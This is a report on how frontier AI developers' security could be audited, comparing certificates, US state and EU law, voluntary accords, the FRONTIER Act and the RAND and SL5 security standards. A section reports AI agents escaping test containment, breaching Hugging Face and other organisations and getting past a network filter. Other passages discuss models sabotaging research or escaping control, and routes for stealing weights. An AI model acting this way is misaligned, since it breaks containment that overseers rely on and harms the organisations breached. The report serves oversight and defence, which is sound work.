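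FedRAMP prescribes controls in more detail, but only for the cloud service offered to federal agencies. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude models became available to agencies through Amazon's and Google's authorised clouds. Those authorisations cover the cloud companies' services, not Anthropic's offices or research systems.

Each of these checks covers research systems only if they are within its scope. Suppose a developer's SOC 2 report covers its business chat product and the interface that other companies' software uses. The released model's weights sit on the servers that run those products, so the accountant will probably look at who can log in to them. But the developer may keep another copy of these weights on a research cluster, where 300 people can experiment with it, and may be training its next model there too. If the cluster is outside the scope, the report doesn't cover the security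 of that copy or the next model, even though a thief would go for whichever copy was easiest to reach.

A company can choose a wider scope, and an ISO certificate can cover the whole organisation, so a customer needs to read the scope statement as well as the name of the standard. None of these certificates is required to release a model, though a customer may refuse to buy without one.

### Reviews by invitation

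Some developers also let outsiders examine their safety claims. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or escape its control. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but had reservations about parts of the analysis. Anthropic has since made risk reports a regular part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing severe risks. Version 3 of the policy, in effect since February 2026, provides for outside review in some circumstances.

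This resembles the review of a safety case more than a compliance audit. If the company's argument assumes that only 40 people can access the weights, the reviewer may be unable to verify this unless the company also gives her the access logs.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. The closest precedent is the NRC's resident inspectors at Vogtle, who read the builder's internal problem reports every day. An evaluator with similar access could notice a weakness months before a yearly auditor arrived. But the NRC's inspectors had legal authority to be there, whereas embedded evaluators rely on a pledge that the company can withdraw. The evaluators' usefulness for security also depends on what they may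 look at, because someone who watches how a model behaves in training won't necessarily find out who can copy its weights.

### The rules side by side

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have enacted rules for frontier developers. The White House has relied on voluntary measures, including an accord with six companies, and a bill called the FRONTIER Act is pending in Congress. Several of the US rules apply when a model is trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table compares the enacted rules, the voluntary measures and the bill with the certificates that developers already hold.

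| | Who is covered | Who checks | Against what | When | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 and ISO certificates | Companies that want them | Accounting firm or certification body | The standard, within the chosen scope | Usually every year | Exceptions in the report, or loss of the certificate |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | No outside auditor | The Act and the developer's own framework | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
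| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | No outside auditor | The Act and the developer's own framework | In force from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Independent auditor hired by the developer | The Act and the developer's own framework | Every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
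| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification organisations and AI auditors | The state | Standards for expertise and independence | Being set up | No unregistered auditor may offer AI audits |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | European Commission or its experts | The Act | When the Commission decides | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
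| June 2026 executive order | Developers that take part | Federal government | Tests of the model | Before release | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal team and outside auditor or evaluator | The company's own controls | No set interval | Board committee oversees repairs; no penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Independent auditor hired by the developer | The developer's own framework, under federal minimum rules | Every year | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
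| FRONTIER Act (bill), assessment | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Licensed verification organisation | Whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | At least every six months | The same fines, or an emergency order if the danger is imminent |

### California and New York: disclosure without an audit

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU AI Act as rules that mainly require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. SB 53 is the model for the other state laws. It requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the developer handles catastrophic risks and protects unreleased model weights. The developer must also publish a report with each new model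 and tell the state about serious incidents. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its framework or makes false statements about it.

Nobody outside the company has to check whether it follows the framework. The attorney general could investigate, but would probably need a complaint from an employee or a visible incident to know where to look. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

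*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can verify. The report also finds that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Without an audit, verification is the weaker part of this approach. A state official can read that a developer restricts access to its weights, but SB 53 does not require anyone to check the access list.

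New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and amendments have made it similar to SB 53. It sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and has long experience examining companies. The office could become a capable regulator, but the Act doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

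### Illinois: the first compulsory audit

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that it is the first US law to require yearly compliance audits of large frontier developers. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

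The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and other later changes, and that had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights against cyber threats from outsiders and its own staff, and the risk from using a model inside the company. The audit therefore covers parts of the business that a certificate for a commercial product may leave out.

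The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with these requirements. She must describe any material deviation, explain the reasons for it, and recommend improvements. She must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have enough authority. The report names everyone who worked on the audit and describes the methods and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

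Suppose a developer's framework limits access to unreleased weights to 60 named employees and requires a monthly review of the list. An auditor who finds that 85 people had access in March and that nobody reviewed the list in April or May can report a clear deviation. If the framework had required only "appropriate access restrictions", she would have had much less to test. The Act doesn't set a limit on access or specify which attackers the weights must be safe from. It requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but not to adopt any particular one.

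This gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A company that makes precise promises can be penalized for breaking them, while a competitor with a looser framework passes. FedRAMP's self-set deadlines have the same weakness, but in Illinois the weakness affects the whole framework.

Access could also be a problem. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make her read them on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes. The Act does not expressly mention interviews or access to computer systems, so an auditor in Illinois may have to argue that she needs both, as a grid auditor does.

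### When the Illinois audit happens, and what follows

Under the Illinois Act, a developer must retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first meets the size test, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the first one could arrive well into 2028. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an early audit may have little past performance to examine. Developers that already publish a framework under SB 53 should have older records, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to examine them.

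Because the audit is not tied to any release, a developer could receive a good report in May and release a model in June that the auditor had never seen. Before or at release, the developer only has to publish its own transparency report, summarizing its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part.

The Act sets one precondition for developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must first file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not its security. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

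The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken its security. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. The public should learn whether the developer substantially complied, but may not learn which control failed.

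The Act doesn't automatically penalise a developer for a bad audit report or require a corrective action plan. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $3 million is about 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. Neither official can use the audit to stop a release.

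Stolen weights can also go unreported. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. A later audit might reveal it, but only if the auditor examined the relevant evidence and the finding was not redacted.

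### California's rules for auditors

California has started by regulating those who assess AI. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and auditing of AI. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

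According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's SB 813, the framework is voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups on safety standards and set requirements for the expertise and methods of the organisations that verify AI. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify these organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the senator's website. By then, developers covered by the Illinois Act will have to start hiring auditors.

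AB 1405 is stricter towards auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. Many frontier developers are headquartered in California, so a firm that audits them for Illinois may need to register in California. But neither law requires a developer to have an audit, before or after a release. Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors, and could consider a bill in 2027.

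### What the European Commission can do

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. The model's provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice, which includes more detailed security commitments, gives providers one way to show that they comply.

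The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can request access through software interfaces or other technical means, including access to the source code. These powers are better suited to testing a model than to checking who can enter the server room, but the Commission can also request security records, and a provider that supplies incorrect information risks a fine.

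Providers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the Act doesn't require regular audits. The Commission steps in when it sees a reason to. But its remedies are much stronger than those in Illinois. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 200 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

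### Voluntary federal measures

The US government has tested some models before release since 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order of June 2026 also addresses government access to models before release. Tam describes the administration's approach as largely voluntary and industry-led, and says it includes a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations.

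Pre-release access lets the government test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network. This testing happens early enough that release could depend on the results, but it evaluates the model and doesn't cover the developer's own security.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document sets out four layers of control, as summarised by the National Law Review:

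1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether they could hack into systems or help with biological or chemical attacks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the internal and external reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

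Banks and other large companies organise their controls in a similar way. It is useful for a board committee to read the auditor's report directly, because managers who want to release a model can't then easily keep bad news from the committee. The Accord also covers training, so an auditor could examine a model before its public release.

But the Accord leaves most of the audit undefined. The *National Law Review* notes that the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test methods and no requirement to publish the results, and doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious problem. The listed risks concern what a model might do, so a company could commission an audit that barely covers theft of the model's weights. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no agency supervises it and nobody can impose a penalty. The Accord does state that it may eventually make sense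 to turn these steps into law.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as a co-sponsor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two committees. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

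The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would create two kinds of outside check. One is a yearly compliance audit, worded much like the Illinois Act's. The auditor would examine whether the developer follows its own framework, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for that framework. If those requirements were specific enough, a developer could no longer pass by promising very little. The auditor would also have an explicit right to see personnel and systems as well as documents, and the developer would have to report unauthorised access to weights even if nobody was hurt.

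An independent verification organisation with a federal licence would assess the largest developers more broadly, judging whether their safeguards are good enough, including for models used only inside the company. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond a compliance audit, because two competent assessors who agree on what happened after reading the same access logs could still disagree on whether a medical breakthrough justifies a small chance of a disaster.

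Under the bill, if the organisation delivered a report on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to describe its repairs. The organisation would then have a week to give an opinion on whether they were adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send its response to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report. The organisation would have to report at least every six months, and sooner if new information overturned an earlier conclusion.

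The bill also partly allows for a shortage of assessors, which held back certification for defence contractors. The assessment duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first licence followed at the end of that year, the duty would begin at the end of 2028. Developers would not lose the right to operate for lack of an assessor, but slow licensing would delay the assessments.

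Neither check would have to come before a release. Under the bill, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. This is a strong power for emergencies, but a developer whose poor security posed no imminent catastrophic risk could keep releasing models while it paid fines and fixed the problems.

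OpenAI supports a federal bill's requirement for independent assessments of AI models but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers about the company's support at a meeting in Washington. OpenAI had not backed a federal mandate of this kind before.

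The bill's future is uncertain. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Trump can veto legislation and has encouraged companies to police themselves. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

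The federal bill could prevent the Illinois audits from ever beginning. The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing their own auditing rules on frontier developers, and its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

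## What standard would an AI developer's security be audited against?

Illinois will have auditors check whether a developer follows its own framework, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill, would do much the same under federal minimum rules. An auditor could instead use a general security standard or one of the newer texts written for AI developers. The choice affects how much protection the audit requires and how often the auditor must use her own judgement to decide whether the developer complies.

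### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

Much of the AI-specific work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which examines what it would take to stop someone from stealing a frontier model. The report sorts attackers into five classes by their money, skill and infrastructure, and defines a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

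| Level | Attackers it should stop | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor authentication, a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, the company's own staff | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
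| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier developers. They listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software or guessing a password. An attacker could also bribe an employee, plant a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a computer, pick up signals that leak from the equipment, or find a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

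The experts helped score how feasible each attack is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The defence against an attack usually belongs to the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1. For example, if an attack scored 1 for criminal syndicates and 3 for state-backed groups, the defence would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company that worries mainly about criminals may never have considered them.

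Strength against one group of attacks doesn't make up for weakness against another. A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician. A points total like the one used for defence contractors would therefore be a poor way to grade a developer, because a developer could score well and still have a gap that lets someone steal its weights.

SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Staff can use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying, and more than one person must approve sensitive actions. Guards check the premises for intruders and hidden devices. An elite outside team with access to the design and code tries to break in. SL3 also includes the 110 NIST requirements that apply to defence contractors.

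At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except for copies used in production. Everyone who enters the area works under supervision, and strict rules stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Protection has to match what the US government requires for top secret intelligence. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

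RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are meant to help security teams make decisions, and many items, such as "elite external team", are too loose to audit as written. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

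Besides a model's weights, a thief might want the techniques and know-how behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to these, with 44 attack routes and its own five security levels. Limits on outgoing data would not stop someone from passing on an important technique in a short conversation.

### Turning the levels into requirements

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level, SL5, into a proper standard. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

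The draft puts every computer with direct access to the weights inside a "weight enclave", which must fit in a single building. The enclave sits within a larger network that has no outside connection. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in the enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. When a model carries out research experiments, the experiments run outside the enclave in confined environments with few privileges.

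The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that FedRAMP also draws from. Many of NIST's controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One calls for entrances with two interlocking doors at "organization-defined locations". The draft fills this blank with every entrance and exit of the protected zones, so an auditor can check compliance by inspecting each one.

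The draft leaves other requirements unspecified. NIST tells organisations to test whether data can leak out but lets them choose how often, and the draft doesn't set a frequency. The draft also requires hardware that caps how fast data can leave an enclave, but it doesn't give a number. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a cap of 1 megabyte a second would let out a few hundred pages of text every second, but copying the whole model would take 23 days. At a tenth of that speed, it would take 231 days. An auditor can measure the cap, but someone else has to decide how long copying the model should take.

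Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leave many others for later versions. They also list problems they can't yet solve. A private company may be unable to vet its staff well enough without government help, and nobody can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It has in mind a company close to automating AI research, and notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so even if everything goes to plan, the protection may arrive no earlier than the models that need it.

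NIST is slowly writing its own overlays. In August 2025 it published a concept paper with five proposed uses, one of them security controls for AI developers, and aimed to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year beginning that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline on predictive AI, the kind that might screen loan applications. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed nothing more advanced in October 2026. NIST had by then renamed the project because an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

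NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the part for developers would link the catalogue's controls to NIST's existing advice on secure AI development and on preventing misuse. Organisations will be able to adopt as much or as little of the overlays as they like. An auditor could use them as criteria only if a law, a contract or the developer's own framework made them binding.

### Who can copy the weights?

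The candidates are easiest to compare on a single question: who can copy a model's weights, and how?

The general security standards let the developer decide most of what it would be audited against. Under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the developer decides who needs access to sensitive information and shows that it enforces that decision. SP 800-53 is more detailed. It offers a control that requires two people to approve certain actions, but the developer chooses which actions, so copying model weights would need two approvals only if the developer included it.

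The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories to state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The Code lists measures for protecting unreleased model weights, such as keeping a register of every device and location that holds them. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. METR (2025) has published an example of a company framework, drawn mainly from the Code, whose measures include encrypting the weights and limiting unmonitored internal access.

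Developers' own commitments vary in form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the California law and the EU Code, and includes a section on security. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the controls follow SOC 2 and several ISO standards, and that OpenAI calls for encrypting unreleased weights in transit. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework directly recommend RAND levels, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities.

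Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. This is more specific than most public statements on the subject, but it describes the company's practice at one time, and an auditor needs a commitment that still applies. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the auditor would have to check which of these measures it still promises.

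| Text | What it demands | Can an auditor answer yes or no? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, ISO 27001 | The company controls access under rules it sets itself | Only against the company's own rules |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Two people approve the actions that the organisation lists | Yes, once there is a list |
| RAND, SL2 | Weights stay on servers; the company blocks improper copies or regularly searches for them; it logs all access | Mostly |
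| RAND, SL3 | Staff use weights only through software that reduces the risk of copying | Partly; someone must judge the software |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Two people approve operations on weights, one of them from the most heavily vetted group; hardware caps outgoing data | Yes on approval; the size of the cap is a judgement |
| EU Code | A register of all copies; alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Yes, unless the company uses an alternative |
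| OpenAI | Encryption of unreleased weights in transit | Yes, but this doesn't settle who may copy them |

Passing the first test can mean very little, because a company whose rules let 2,000 people copy the weights would pass if exactly those 2,000 had access. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to copy the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the company cuts the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers use a model without reading its weights would ease this disagreement, because many people could then work with the model even if very few could copy it.

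### What the general standards leave out

General standards cover much of what an AI developer needs. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AICM v1 Coverage Analysis* compares SP 800-53 with 243 requirements that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote for AI. It estimates average coverage at 74 per cent and rates only two requirements as weakly covered. However, the requirements address ordinary uses of AI as well as frontier models, and some of the gaps matter much more for a developer guarding its own weights.

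Most companies encrypt their valuable files and decrypt them when needed. A popular model's weights, however, are in use day and night on many machines, and the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Encrypting the stored file doesn't protect the copy in a chip's memory. But the weights are easier to defend because they are so large. A cap on outgoing data can make stealing terabytes very slow, though it couldn't protect a 16-digit card number.

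Many standards are also a poor fit for research clusters. They call for an organisation to approve software before it runs and to review important changes, but a research team may run new code every day and rearrange its machines every week. Under RAND's SL2, researchers may make untracked copies of the weights, as long as the company regularly searches for copies that break the rules. The SL5 draft is far stricter, but only inside the enclave, so researchers can still test unreviewed code elsewhere on the isolated network.

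General audits rarely examine the security of accelerators, the specialised processors that AI models run on. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks. To get these weaknesses fixed, a developer has to persuade the manufacturer years in advance, before the design is final. Every developer would therefore fail a standard that required chips without them immediately.

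General standards are also written for networks where people or ordinary programs use the accounts. A frontier model may write code, log in to other machines and look for a way round an obstacle. *SAFE-AI*, from the US research organisation MITRE, advises organisations to identify AI-specific threats when they choose and assess controls. But even the AI-specific texts have concentrated on theft. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to escape or sabotage research as a kind of insider, but leave measures specific to this threat for a later version.

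### When models got out of their tests

Several incidents in 2026 showed that this threat is real. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that can act on computers on their own. The agents were supposed to be contained, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation that METR published in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

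On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with cases going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. All of these incidents happened during testing or training, so an audit limited to commercial products would have missed them.

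Ordinary security requirements already cover much of what went wrong. SP 800-53 requires that a system connect to outside networks only through controlled points, which the organisation must monitor. An auditor applying this rule to a test environment would have asked what each machine could reach, and for proof that someone had tried to break out of the environment before the agents got out.

RAND's SL3 requires frequently comparing a system's actual settings with an approved set. For a test of hacking skills, these settings would include the list of permitted targets and whether the machines are connected to the internet. Knight Capital's technician missed one of eight servers, and an evaluation can go wrong in the same way if one machine is mistakenly left online.

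Outside test contractors need supervision too. RAND requires a review of suppliers' security at SL2, and at SL3 the whole supply chain has to be as secure as the developer. If a contractor runs the test on its own machines, an auditor would want a contract that states who sets the network rules, who watches the agents and who can stop them. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations while it improved its security.

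It's unclear whether an audit would have prevented any of this. A developer may build a test environment and delete it within a week, so a yearly auditor would probably never see it. The auditor could check that the company requires an isolation test before each run, and ask for the records from past runs. But a capable model may find a way out that the test's designers never considered. OpenAI treats the problem as wider than a few wrong settings. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

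### The company's promises or a common standard?

The case for auditing developers against their own promises is that they know their systems best and can change a framework faster than a legislature can change a law. RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved in this direction, because a fixed list of requirements can distract from an organisation's real weaknesses. A company may also promise more than a regulator would have been willing to require.

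But promises tend to be vague on the most important points. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, this requirement also applies during development. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, on the advice of an internal group and with oversight from a board committee. An auditor could confirm that the group met and wrote its advice, but she would need some measure of her own to judge whether the risks had been "sufficiently minimized". This became a practical question in August 2026, when OpenAI reported early evidence that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

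Companies also choose their promises with their own interests in mind. RAND warns that organisations left to themselves can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. It considers this reasonable when only the company's money is at stake, but not when a theft could harm everyone else.

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of governing developers' security. Government-enforced standards could be the strictest, including protection against hostile states, but would cost developers the most. Approval for federal use would cover only companies that want government business, and overly strict requirements might deter them. An industry-run certificate would probably be more lenient, because companies might not join if it were strict. Self-regulation would cost nothing extra, but security would vary between companies.

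A common standard also needs experts to write it, and many of them work for the companies it would cover. The SL5 draft thanks senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic for their contributions, though this doesn't mean they endorse all of it. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's report, runs Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. The power industry similarly votes on its own security rules, and regulators took years to close the gaps in them.

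Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against both its own promises and outside criteria, including the industry's best practice. An auditor could then fault a company that kept its promises but promised too little. The auditor would also have a lot of discretion, because there is no written standard of best practice that all developers accept.

A law might specify what kind of attacker a developer must be able to stop and set a few fixed requirements, such as a register of all copies and approval by two people. The developer would then choose the remaining measures and commit to them in enough detail for an auditor to test. Somebody would still have to decide which security level each model needs, because RAND's scale doesn't cover that.

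Fixed requirements could start at SL1 and SL2, where the experts already agree. But SL2 doesn't protect against insiders, so a developer could meet that minimum even if a single dishonest employee could steal the model. SL3 would need some drafting before an auditor could use it, and much of that work would be replacing words such as "frequent" and "elite" with numbers and qualifications. Even SL3 isn't designed to stop a foreign intelligence service that badly wants a model, and no finished standard yet covers the levels above it.

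## How would an audit of an AI developer's security be carried out?

Once a developer has requirements specific enough to test, an auditor can check whether it meets them using much the same methods as grid and payment auditors. But a thief needs to copy the weights only once, so even a low failure rate is not very reassuring. The auditor also learns where the weights are and how to reach them, which makes her a target for bribery or hacking.

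Fenwick is an imaginary AI developer with 3,000 staff and contractors. It promises in its framework that anyone who leaves will lose access to its model weights within 24 hours, and an auditor has to find out whether it kept this promise in the year to 30 June 2027.

### Scope and asset list

The auditor first needs a list of everything an attacker could use to get the weights. Fenwick's list includes:

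- the weights of released and unreleased models, and the checkpoints, which are copies saved during training
- the training code, because someone who can change it could make a training run send the weights elsewhere
- the clusters where Fenwick trains and runs its models
- the cloud companies that rent machines to Fenwick, and the contractors that test its models
- the login system, the backups and the activity logs

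Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the system she examined but wrong about the company. This can happen when a SOC 2 report leaves out the research cluster. They note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, misses what happens while the company uses it internally, and that many risks depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model itself.

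Fenwick draws up the asset list itself, so the auditor checks it against records kept for other purposes, such as invoices. If an invoice shows that Fenwick rents a cluster missing from the list, she asks what runs there. Brundage and colleagues say that a company that can't account for its computing power may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

She compiles the list of leavers in the same way. Fenwick's security team gives her the names of 221 people who left during the year and had an account on a system that holds weights. She finds another 19 in the payroll and the contractors' invoices, which brings the total to 240. Those 19 worked for outside firms, and their accounts close automatically on a date that Fenwick sets when the contract begins. If one of them quits early, the account could stay open for weeks.

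She and Fenwick also agree that "departure" means the end of the person's last shift, and that "access" means any password, key or badge that would let the person open, copy or move the weights.

In one regime that Mitch and colleagues outline, the developer would register its models, assess itself and submit a security plan, which the government would review before inspecting the company. An auditor could then start from a plan that the regulator had already approved.

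### Documents, interviews and settings

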